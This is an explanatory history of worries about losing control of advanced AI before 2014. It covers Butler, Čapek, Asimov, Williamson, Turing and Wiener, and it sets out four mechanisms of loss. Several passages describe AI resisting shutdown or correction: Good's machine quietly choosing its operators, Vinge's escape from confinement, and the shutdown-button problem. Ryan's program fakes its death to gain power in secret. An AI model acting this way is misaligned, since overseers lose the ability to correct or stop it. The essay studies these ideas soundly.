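# A history of loss-of-control concerns about advanced AI before 2014

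## What does losing control of advanced AI mean, and what changed around 2014?

Losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct or stop them. The English writer Samuel Butler published a version of this worry in 1863, before the technology existed. The mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good restated it for electronic computers in the 1950s and 1960s, and a small circle of futurists and philosophers took it up again in the 1990s. It reached a wide audience in 2014, when Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*.

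The nearest thing to an official definition comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that governments asked for after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. They describe scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) come to operate outside anyone's control, and in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". In their glossary, the last condition is instead that there is "no clear path to regaining control". A scenario can fit the main text but not the glossary. For example, if engineers could recover control only by shutting down most of a country's data centres for a month, doing so would be extremely costly, but the path would be clear.

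Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions across laws, policy papers and academic work and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require that the loss be irreversible. Some writers reserve the term for machines more intelligent than people, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Stix and colleagues propose three grades: deviation (some harm, easily contained), bounded loss of control (great damage, hard but possible to contain) and strict loss of control (permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction). Butler's scenario fits this scale badly. He imagined people surviving permanently as an inferior race under the machines, and Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain.

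People often confuse loss of control with unemployment, misuse and ordinary accidents. When a machine takes over a clerk's work, the clerk may lose a livelihood, but the employer still decides what the machine does and can switch it off. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat unemployment as a separate risk. They also separate misuse, where the machine does what its user wants and the user is the source of the harm, as with a fraudster or a group planning a cyberattack. Accidents with simple machines are closer to loss of control, but a boiler that bursts and kills people does nothing to stop anyone repairing it. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control with ordinary reliability failures, under "malfunctions", but distinguish it by the much greater capabilities a system would need to undermine human oversight.

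These categories overlap. Someone could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control, which would begin as misuse and become loss of control. Older authors also mixed these concerns. In a 1959 passage, Good moved within two sentences from people no longer needing to work to the possible extermination of the human race.

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The definition comes from Bostrom, and Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) note in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that he deliberately left open how anyone would build one. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. In Bostrom's best-known example, the final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the system gathers raw materials and fends off interference only because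 both lead to more paperclips. "Goal" here describes the pattern of a system's behaviour and does not imply that the system has feelings.

### Four ways of losing control

The warnings written between 1863 and 2013 describe four rather different ways in which people could end up without control.

Machines might displace people by competition, without any machine disobeying. People keep improving machines because each improvement benefits them, and eventually the machines are stronger. Butler argued in his essay *Darwin among the Machines* that people were making their own successors by adding every day to the power and self-regulation of machines. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of the early literature, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that machines merely as clever as people would already have enormous advantages in competitive situations.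 Butler, a satirist, called for the destruction of every machine. But Moravec thought people had very little choice but to continue, since only a large and competent culture could survive the next lethal virus or asteroid.

People might also come to depend on machines and hand over their decisions. In 1966 the British author C. Maxwell Cade described this as a dilemma for governments. A state that had paid for a machine of superhuman intelligence would want to use it for major questions of policy. If officials restricted the information it received, its advice would be poor. If they did not, the machine's judgement would in effect govern the country. But if the state refused to build one, a rival that built one and accepted its rule would come to dominate, which is the competition argument again, applied to states. Bengio and colleagues call the general pattern, in which wide adoption and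 over-reliance erode human control, "passive" loss of control. Their chapter on loss of control focuses on "active" cases instead, so much of the older literature falls outside the chapter that now supplies the standard definition.

A machine might pursue a badly stated goal. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve and obey people and guard them from harm do so by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists. This fault is now called goal misspecification, meaning that the goal a designer writes down is an imperfect stand-in for the one they meant. It is harder to fix than it looks, as Burden and colleagues show with the example of a system told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. The system can never be fully certain that it has counted correctly, and each recount makes success slightly more probable,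 so it keeps counting. If the goal sets no limit on checking, the system has a reason to turn the whole planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

Finally, a machine might resist correction. People usually reply to the other three worries by saying that someone can always pull the plug. Good answered that reply in 1970. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine (his term for one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person) could recommend who should operate it. It could ensure that its operators were well paid, and pick older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. None of these steps requires force, and each would look like sensible advice at the time. The novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar argument in 1993 about confinement (keeping an AI cut off from the world except for a narrow channel). He asked readers to imagine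 being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of subjective time, he argued, the prisoner would surely think of helpful advice that incidentally opened the door.

Designing a system that doesn't resist shutdown is also difficult. Burden and colleagues summarise a later analysis by Nate Soares and others of a system that has a shutdown button and assigns a value to every outcome. If the system values shutdown less than continuing to run, it has reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it values shutdown more, it has reason to behave so badly that someone presses it. Setting the two values equal does not help much, because the system can then gamble recklessly and force a shutdown whenever the gamble fails.

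Keeping the four apart is useful because an objection to one may not apply to the others. Showing that machines have no will of their own would answer some stories of rebellion, but not the concerns about competition or dependence, which can happen without one. The remedies also differ. A better-specified goal might have saved Williamson's humans, but Cade's governments would need some agreement with their rivals.

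### Five periods, and a line at 2014

The history falls into five rough periods, which overlap at the edges.

- From 1863, satire and fiction carry the idea. After Butler comes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots destroy the whole human race except for one survivor.
- From about 1950 the first computer scientists take it up. John von Neumann lectures in 1948 and 1949 on automata that could build more complex automata than themselves, Turing says in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Wiener publishes his warning in *Science* in 1960. Good adds the intelligence explosion, the rapid growth that results when machines design better machines.
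- The quiet decades run from about 1970. Good proposes an association to study the implications and hopes for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. What follows is mostly scattered essays and novels.
- From 1993, the year of Vinge's essay on the coming "singularity", futurists and the first organisations take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000, and Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.
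- Between 2008 and 2013 the argument moves into academic papers and expert panels, including one that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convenes in 2008–09.

Burden and colleagues divide this history by method rather than by who was talking, which is the basis of the five periods. They put the main break at the turn of the millennium. Before it they see speculation, and after it they see attempts to reason about AI systems using decision theory.

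On either scheme, 2014 is a usable place to stop. Burden and colleagues treat *Superintelligence* as the culmination of the earlier era, and suggest that its press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk may have contributed to the surge in research and funding that followed. Their caution seems right, because the boom in AI itself would probably have brought more attention to AI safety even without the book. Neural networks, an old technique, had begun to succeed on a new scale in 2012, and researchers soon had systems that could recognise images and play Atari games at a human level. The book and the boom came too close together for anyone to separate their effects with confidence.

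The year 2014 is an imprecise dividing line. Bostrom mostly gathered ideas that were already in circulation, and he was not the first to put them in a book. Moravec's *Mind Children* dates from 1988, and the astronomer Martin Rees discussed the singularity, sceptically, in *Our Final Century* (2003). The year Bostrom's book came out was also partly a matter of chance. People were discussing the planned book at a workshop after a 2011 conference, and Muehlhauser was citing it as "forthcoming" in 2012, when several of its coinages were already in use. A forecast in the comments under Muehlhauser's timeline gave a 75 per cent chance of publication between October 2013 and April 2014. The book came out later than that, mostly because of delays at the publisher, according to the same thread.

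### What the record consists of

The surviving evidence consists of essays, a play, novels, lectures, a few technical papers, email list archives and panel reports. Many of the arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published first came up on the extropians list, an email forum for futurists that opened in 1991. Its participants had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and Muehlhauser judged it nearly impossible to get everyone's permission to release them. He thought the public archive began in 1998, but a reader found messages from 1996 and 1997 in it, so about five years of messages are still not public.

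Muehlhauser compiled the fullest timelines in 2012, when he was head of SIAI. He listed only "significant novel ideas and arguments" about AI as a potential catastrophe, so he left out Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, which concerns only the possibility of AI. He stopped at 1993 because, he explained, interest grew and new ideas came much faster after that.

The rule is reasonable for finding out who said something first. It is less useful for showing what people believed in a given decade, because a list of firsts doesn't show which ideas were repeated, ignored or popular. When a reader suggested adding *The Terminator* (1984) because most people think of it when they think of AI risk, Muehlhauser replied that it had introduced no important new idea. He was probably right, but the film still shaped public opinion more than most of the entries on his list.

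Muehlhauser's labels add to the impression of steady progress. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser calls this a "treacherous turn", a phrase from Bostrom's then-unpublished book. The label makes Ryan look like an early contributor to a research programme that did not yet exist.

Muehlhauser's list also leaves out critics. One commenter accused him of cherry-picking, saying that many qualified people doubted the whole idea. When asked to name someone who had criticised it before 1993, the commenter replied that nobody bothers to attack an idea until it becomes popular. As far as the thread shows, neither side had searched very hard, so the lack of a name is weak evidence that there were no critics.

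The largest question is whether these authors were in touch with one another at all. Muehlhauser wrote that the ideas changed gradually "as they passed from mind to mind", but in the comments he also hoped that the timeline would help people estimate how often thinkers reach such conclusions independently. A list of dates cannot show whether an idea was passed on or reached independently. Some of the links are real. Vinge, for example, drew heavily on Good. But in 2006, some forty years after Good's best-known paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major existing works to cite, even though he had by then run a research programme on the subject for years.

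## How did satire and fiction imagine machines taking control?

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he published *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. He wrote it as a letter to the editor and signed it "Cellarius". He had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and he applied its reasoning to machinery.

In Darwin's theory, nature preserves the variations that help an organism survive. In Butler's version, people keep and improve the machines that serve them, and the rest die out. His example is the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, the American botanist Asa Gray was perhaps the first to publish this kind of comparison, in 1860. He imagined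 boats that could breed, with shipwrecks removing the worst designs. Butler went further than Gray, who only wanted to explain Darwin's theory, by asking where the evolution of machines would end.

Butler thought people would end up in the position of horses and dogs. The machines would treat them kindly, because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build their successors. This protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and Butler expected people to work towards that themselves, since it would be in their interest. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He argued that if anyone called this impossible, their reply proved that people were already slaves. That last step is a trick, because either answer confirms his view, even though a country that refuses to scrap its railways may simply prefer to have them.

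Butler expanded the argument in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have outlawed machinery. He argued that machines could reproduce as a group even if no single machine copied itself, since clover cannot reproduce without bees and only some members of an ant colony breed. Most machines, he noted, were already made by other machines. The novel also introduced the concern that machines would "so equalise men's powers" that weak people would survive as easily as strong ones, and the human body would waste away over the generations.

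In 1910 *Century Path*, an American Theosophist newsletter, objected to such comparisons, arguing that technology evolves only when people consciously select it. That is true, but Butler's argument already assumes it. Although each buyer consciously chooses a better machine, nobody chooses the overall result, so the objection would succeed only if people could also agree to stop.

### Did Butler mean it?

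Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought Butler was mocking Darwin. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler denied this and called the idea that machines would supplant people "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first developed it "for mere fun" and had put it in the novel to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. He had kept quiet about this partly because the book already contained as much heresy as it could bear.

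Butler admired Darwin and had an obvious reason to placate him, but he also repeated the denial in public. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and said he was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book he was aiming at. He then told Darwin, in *Letter no. 8361* of the Darwin Correspondence Project, that the new edition made clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

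*Babbage Meets Darwin* takes Butler more seriously, treating the speeches in *Erewhon* as his own views because they grew out of his earlier articles. But if the first article was a joke, a longer version could be one too. The novel also gives the machine chapters to two imaginary writers, one who wants machines destroyed and another who regards them as extra limbs that people carry outside their bodies. Critical Posthumanism's *Butler, Samuel* finds a serious idea that both writers share, that people and machines form each other. Even the writer who wants machines destroyed admits that a person "thinks as he thinks" because of what machines have done to him. On this reading, Erewhon's ban on machines could never restore a human nature free of technology, because no such nature ever existed.

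Butler probably did not expect machines to take over but did believe something close to the second writer's view of machines as limbs. He had first set out that idea in an 1865 article, *Lucubratio Ebria*, and in 1901 he recalled that it had led him to a theory of heredity that he still considered "quite sound". He never said anything like that about the war on machines. The novelist E. M. Forster, who learned from him, praised Butler's habit of muddling the actual and the impossible until readers could not tell them apart.

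Whether Butler was sincere affects his place in this history, but not whether his argument works. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists him as recommending that people give up machine technology, and quotes his call for "war to the death" without indicating that it might be satire. Butler himself thought the analogy between machines and a species with interests was specious, so anyone using his argument in earnest should say which part survives that criticism. The claim that many separately sensible improvements can make people dependent on machines without anyone choosing it does not rely on the analogy.

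### Machines without minds

In *Shadows of the Coming Race*, a chapter of her last book (1879), the novelist George Eliot wrote a conversation between Trost, who is optimistic about technology, and a gloomier narrator. The narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. These machines replace unskilled workers first and eventually the most intellectual ones, while people grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" from relying on them.

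Eliot's new idea was that the successors might have no inner life. Her narrator suggests that consciousness could be a handicap, an "idle parasite" on the work of the mind, and that machines could replace humans partly because they lack it. The planet would then fill with beings that make speeches and hold discussions without experiencing anything, a prospect the narrator finds desolate. In 1970 I. J. Good described much the same outcome, a "zombie world" of complex machines after human extinction. He thought such a world would be pointless, but he gave it a utility of zero, which made it better than societies in which most people live in misery.

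Butler complained that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. She may have, but she could also have reached the idea on her own. She had read *Origin of Species* within days of its publication and knew Darwin personally, and her partner was writing about whether animals are machines. When her narrator is asked where such ideas come from, he replies that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". A paper by the economist Alfred Marshall is better evidence that people reached such ideas independently. In about 1867 he read *Ye Machine* to a discussion club in Cambridge. It described a device of wheels and bands that learns by association and makes slightly varied copies of itself, so that natural selection favours the copies best at finding fuel. A powerful one might discover laws of nature unknown to people and dig for its own coal. The paper was not published until 1994, so it can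 hardly have influenced the novelists who followed.

In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine feeds, heals and entertains them while they exchange ideas. Nobody alive understands the whole system, and one day its "mending apparatus" breaks down. People complain about each new fault and then get used to it, until everything fails and they die. Forster acknowledged his debt to Butler, and the weak bodies of his characters recall *Erewhon*. But Butler's people lose their position to thriving machines, whereas Forster's are helpless when their machine stops working. They can no longer correct it, but it never opposes them, so the story shows only half of what loss of control usually means.

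### Revolt and self-improvement

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot" into English. In the play, a factory makes robots from living material to serve as cheap workers without feelings. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of early stories about evolving machines, the robots revolt because a scientist at the factory gives some of them more human traits, such as pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters. The scientist did not foresee the effects of this design change. Butler's machines, by contrast, gain power without having any feelings.

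Čapek also considered how people might control the robots. The robots cannot make more of themselves without a secret formula, so the humans plan to bargain with the formula when the robots surround the factory. The plan fails because one of the humans, Helena, has already burned the manuscript containing the formula. The robots kill nearly everyone and then face extinction themselves. Taylor and Dorin point out that Čapek is the only author they survey who considers at any length whether people could control the robots' reproduction. Mary Shelley had touched on the question a century earlier in *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein abandons the companion he is making for his creature because he fears the pair would have children who might threaten the human species.

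Stories in American magazines of the 1920s and 1930s added machines that design their own successors. In *Automata* (1929), the British writer S. Fowler Wright made this the last stage of a takeover. John W. Campbell, later an influential editor, used the idea in *The Last Evolution* (1932), where people and intelligent machines live together peacefully until aliens invade. The machines respond by designing a more intelligent machine, which designs a better one, and so on for several rounds. The final machine defeats the invaders, but by then no other intelligent species is left on Earth. One of the last two humans consoles himself that machines can make overnight the kind of evolutionary step that takes flesh thousands of years.

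Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart, describes self-improvement even more clearly. A humanlike race on another planet builds a thinking machine and tells it to make better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after all their needs, and over time they lose their intelligence and begin to worship it. The machine concludes that its help is harming them and leaves the planet.

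In both of Campbell's stories, the machines improve themselves rapidly and remain friendly. Aliens destroy humanity in the first story, and comfort ruins another race in the second. Campbell described something close to an intelligence explosion but didn't treat it as a cause of losing control. Good connected such an explosion with loss of control in 1959, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

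### Rules that machines obey

Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers, and in the 1940s he wrote a series about robots with built-in safeguards. His Three Laws of Robotics appear in full in *Runaround* (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

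The plot of *Runaround* depends on these laws not being a strict ranking. Each one acts on the robot's brain with a force that varies with the situation. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some but doesn't say that it is urgent, so the Second Law acts only weakly. Speedy's builders had strengthened the Third Law because Speedy was expensive, and a danger near the selenium pool could destroy the robot. As Speedy approaches, the danger grows until the two forces are equal. If it goes closer, self-protection drives it back, and if it retreats, the order draws it in again, so it circles the pool for hours, babbling as if drunk, while the engineers run out of time.

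Every part of this system works as designed. The engineers first try to break the deadlock with chemicals that increase the danger near the pool, but this only moves the point of balance further out. Finally Powell walks into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law outweighs everything else. The remedy works only because the robot still follows that law and Powell is willing to risk his life.

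In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), Asimov applied the First Law to politics. Four great Machines manage the world's economy, and small errors begin to appear, such as overproduction at a steelworks or delays on a canal. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their instructions in order to discredit them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues that the Machines anticipated the disobedience and arranged the errors so that these opponents lose their influential posts with as little harm as possible. In her view, the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and they must protect themselves first because humanity depends on them.

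Byerley finds this horrible because people have lost any say in their own future. Calvin replies that they never had one. Wars, the climate and economic forces had always governed them, and the Machines at least understand those forces. Her answer is serious, but it overlooks that people who came to understand an economic force better could sometimes change their policy. The Machines would foresee the change and work around it, and they keep their plans secret so that nobody feels robbed of a choice.

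In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines called humanoids follow an equally well-intentioned rule, to guard people from harm, but interpret it very broadly. They forbid people to drive or to use tools that could cut them, and they treat unhappiness as a condition to cure, with brain surgery if necessary. The humanoids leave people with nothing to do, whereas Asimov's Machines interfere secretly and leave daily life much as it was.

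The inventor, Sledge, made matters worse by being cautious. He had seen people turn his earlier discoveries into weapons, so he built the humanoids' central brain so that no human could tamper with its directive. When he sees what he has done and tries to destroy the central brain, the machines stop him and operate on his own brain to make him forget why he wanted to. Speedy's engineers could appeal to a stronger law, but Sledge had deliberately removed any equivalent because he trusted his rule more than he trusted people.

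### Command, concealment and *The Terminator*

The Cold War gave writers a reason for their characters to build machines that nobody could switch off. In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), Western forces are losing a long war with the East, so they design robots that hunt soldiers, repair themselves and manufacture their own replacements. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so they develop new types unsupervised.

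In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a computer, Colossus, control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain to protect it from saboteurs. The builders make sure that nobody can disable it, including themselves, because a deterrent that an enemy could disable would not deter. Colossus then discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. The superpowers' competition explains why both machines exist and why both are invulnerable, but the machines themselves join forces. *AI Risk & Opportunity* instead presents the novel as an arms race in which one computer improves itself enough to take control of the planet.

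In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program learns to break into computers and spreads from one to the next, without any government handing it power. John Brunner had introduced the idea of a program that spreads between computers two years earlier in *The Shockwave Rider*. P-1 discovers how to make itself more intelligent, gathers more computing resources, and fakes its own death so that nobody looks for it. The faked death adds a problem that the earlier stories lack, since P-1's opponents think they have already won, while in *Colossus* everyone soon knows that the machine is in charge.

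James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) fixed the popular image of machines taking control. Most people remember a metal skeleton with red eyes, sent from the future to kill a woman. The film explains the machines' victory in a few lines. A soldier from the future says that people connected a new defence computer to everything and trusted it to run it all. He says it came to see all people as a threat and decided on extermination in a microsecond. The film doesn't develop the old theme of delegating control to machines, or explain why the computer saw its own side as a threat.

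### How much did the stories anticipate?

The table sets each work beside the later argument it most resembles.

| Work | Date | Mechanism | Later argument it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin among the Machines* | 1863 | People select better machines until they become the machines' keepers | Displacement through competition |
| *Erewhon* | 1872 | Machines reproduce as a group while human abilities waste away | Passive loss of control through over-reliance |
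| *Shadows of the Coming Race* | 1879 | Machines without consciousness outdo people at all work | Good's "zombie world" |
| *The Machine Stops* | 1909 | Nobody can repair the system that keeps everyone alive | Passive loss of control through over-reliance |
| *R.U.R.* | 1921 | A change of design gives robots a motive to revolt | Unintended goals |
| *The Last Evolution* | 1932 | Machines rapidly design better machines | Intelligence explosion |
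| *The Machine* | 1935 | A machine improves itself and its makers decay | Intelligence explosion and over-reliance |
| *Runaround* | 1942 | Two built-in rules cancel each other out | Goal misspecification |
| *With Folded Hands* | 1947 | Protection from harm abolishes freedom | Goal misspecification and resistance to correction |
| *The Evitable Conflict* | 1950 | Machines protect themselves for humanity's sake | Instrumental convergence |
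| *Colossus* | 1966 | Rival states arm computers that nobody can disable | Arms race for superintelligence |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* | 1977 | A program hides while it gains power | Treacherous turn |
| *The Terminator* | 1984 | A defence computer turns on everyone | Sudden takeover |

The right-hand column makes the stories look more prophetic than they are. Interesting Literature's *Samuel Butler's Erewhon* (2018) calls Butler "the grandfather of the idea underpinning The Terminator", but the two share little beyond machines that dominate people. Butler's machines need people and keep them alive, and they come to power "in the course of ages". Taylor and Dorin, who are usually careful, also overstate the resemblance when they find that Butler's work strongly foreshadows interest in the technological singularity. The modern idea depends on machines that exceed human intelligence and, in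 Good's version, quickly design their own successors. In Butler's letter, people design the machines, and this takes a very long time. Campbell and Wright come much closer to the modern idea.

Some of the labels are too general for any single plot to support. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, and a story about one program trying to survive is little evidence about agents in general. Asimov came nearer to the argument behind it, because his Machines protect themselves only as a means to a goal that has nothing to do with survival. Williamson's humanoids are a good example of a badly stated goal, but he wasn't offering a theory of machine goals. He later traced the story to the mood after the atomic bomb, when well-meant inventions of every kind seemed likely to end in disaster.

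Selection is also a problem, because writers produced so many robot stories in these decades that someone who already knows the later arguments can find a match for almost any of them. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and acknowledge a possible dystopian bias in the works they reviewed, most of them by young white men. Even so, their survey includes hopeful predictions that a list of works anticipating the later arguments would leave out. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal expected people to merge with machines and did not expect anyone to let artificial life evolve freely outside experiments.

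The stories deserve credit for working out mechanisms in detail. Butler's account of competition and Forster's of dependence are complete enough to dispute, and *Runaround* shows how sensible rules can combine badly. But a writer chooses how a story ends, so none of these works is evidence of how likely its outcome is. It is also hard to show that the stories influenced later researchers, with the clear exception of Turing, who referred to Butler by name in his 1951 warning.

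## Why did Turing and Wiener think machines could escape human control?

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both cited Butler and thought people could lose control of computers, but for different reasons. Turing expected machines to become more intelligent than people. Wiener thought this could happen much earlier, if machines worked faster than the people in charge of them and carried out a badly chosen purpose exactly.

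### Turing's two talks of 1951

Turing gave two talks on BBC radio in 1951, and later writers have run them together.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He agreed that most commercial machines do one job over and over, which makes the belief look plausible. He also accepted that, because of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, any machine for testing proofs would sometimes fail where a mathematician could find the answer. But mathematicians make mistakes, and Turing thought they could not hit on new methods otherwise. A machine that closely imitated a mind would make mistakes too, and would occasionally say something new and interesting.

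Turing thought such a machine would have to learn, so he proposed to start with a fairly simple one and educate it. It would keep an indexed record of every statement it received or made and every move in its games of chess or Go. When it had to make a choice, it would look up what it had chosen in similar situations and whether the outcome had been good or bad. A schoolmaster would supply "good" and "bad" by pressing two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. In time the machine would learn to recognise other signs, such as the schoolmaster's anger, and he would rarely need the keys. The schoolmaster should not know the details of the machine's inner workings, to prove that the learning was genuine. Turing also wanted a random element, so that the lessons would not completely determine the machine's behaviour.

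In this scheme nobody writes down what the machine will end up doing. That is a reason to worry about control, but Turing based his warning, which comes in the last few lines, only on the machines' ability. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

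Turing did not explain why people could not dismiss a machine cleverer than they are, as a minister can dismiss a cleverer adviser. He also did not suggest that machines would design better machines, an idea Good added.

In the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) made the narrower argument that it is not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. The BBC broadcast it on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July.

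In this talk he said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humanity, which he said nobody worries about because people have lived with them for a long time without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

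Turing warns of different things in the two talks. In the first, he describes machines taking control and says nothing about switching them off. In the second, he mentions an off switch and gives a rough date, but the harm he describes is to human pride. He brings up the switch only to say that people would feel humbled even if it worked, and he does not say whether it would.

### Was Turing joking?

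Turing was speaking to a public that had been reading alarming stories about computers for five years. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Lord Mountbatten gave a speech in October 1946 about an "electronic brain" that might one day play mediocre chess. Newspapers later predicted that machines would reduce people to "degenerate serfs", and one described a trial version of Turing's computer as nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The Oxford article presents Turing as "a voice of sanity" who made fun of both the pessimists and the enthusiasts.

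Turing certainly made fun of the enthusiasts. In 1949 he told a newspaper that a machine could write a sonnet but that another machine would appreciate it better. The evidence that his warnings were also mockery is weaker. Oxford University Press treats his mention of *Erewhon* as a sign that his remark about pigs and rats was ironic, but it merges two separate talks, and he made one remark in each. It also quotes him as calling the danger "remote" but leaves out that he called it "not astronomically remote" and said it could certainly cause anxiety.

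Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in 2004, dismissed the takeover passages as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot later called them gentle mockery with a serious edge, and thought Turing seemed almost to welcome the idea of humanity being taught a lesson. Other scholars read the passages as satire of intellectuals who treated their own thinking as proof that humans were superior.

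Turing's other writings support this last reading best, because he kept returning to the theme. In 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that computers would replace both the "servants" who fed in their cards and the "masters" who wrote their instructions. His 1948 list of objections to thinking machines began with people's unwillingness to admit that they could have intellectual rivals, and he added that intellectual people had more to lose. In 1950 he named this the "heads in the sand" objection. He repeated the joke in the heretical theory, where he said that intellectuals would fear for their jobs but would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

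Turing may have meant what he said even when he was being satirical. Denis Williams, who knew him at Cambridge, recalled that he often mixed joking with seriousness. Turing plainly believed that machines could match and exceed human thought, since he defended the possibility year after year, including in technical papers. It is harder to tell whether he expected them to take control. He said so in a single sentence that referred listeners to a satirical novel, and he recommended no precautions.

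### Wiener's earlier warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and named the field in a 1948 book. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a system acts, takes in information about the result and corrects itself. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) explains that cybernetics treated a person's deliberate movement and a torpedo following its target as essentially the same kind of process.

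In 1949 *The New York Times* asked Wiener to describe "the ultimate machine age". According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over technology, the editor rejected two drafts, then asked for another copy of the first so that he could combine them. Wiener refused, and the newspaper printed none of it until 2013. In *The Machine Age*, Wiener (1949) warned that machines would do what people asked, which might not be what they should have asked for. He already illustrated this with stories about wishes that go wrong. He also worried about jobs, and predicted factories with almost no employees and an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". His popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) discussed the risk of machines dehumanising people.

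Wiener could also be calm about the dangers of machines. In a 1952 paper on automatic machinery, he wrote that machines were far less complex than the human organism and that their dangers came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any independent will. The quotation comes from comments by Arthur Samuel (1981), the IBM engineer whose checkers program gave Wiener his best evidence. Samuel thought the 1952 paper much more level-headed than what came later.

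### The argument of 1960

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by attacking the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put in. Many people took this to mean that they could always change what a machine was doing, and so dismissed Butler's predictions. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's time had only power, while modern machines also did some thinking and communicating.

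Wiener conceded that people may well be able, in principle, to understand the behaviour of any machine they build eventually. But he argued that a machine could finish its task long before anyone worked out how it was doing it, and that people might need years or even generations to catch up. By then their criticism would be useless, just as a driver may see a wall but brake only after the car has hit it. This could happen with a machine that was faster than its operator but no more intelligent.

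Wiener described programs that played checkers to show that machines could already surprise their makers. The simplest kind scores each possible move by weighing factors such as the pieces won or lost and how freely the remaining pieces can move, then plays the move with the highest score. Its weights are fixed, so a trick that beats it once will keep beating it. A learning program stops from time to time and calculates which weights would have fitted best with winning in its past games. It then plays with the new weights, so a trick that beat it before may fail.

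Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were clearly better than the person who had programmed them. In 1959, Samuel gave a shorter time of 8 or 10 hours for his own program. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, but no information about how important each factor was, or even whether it was an advantage or a disadvantage.

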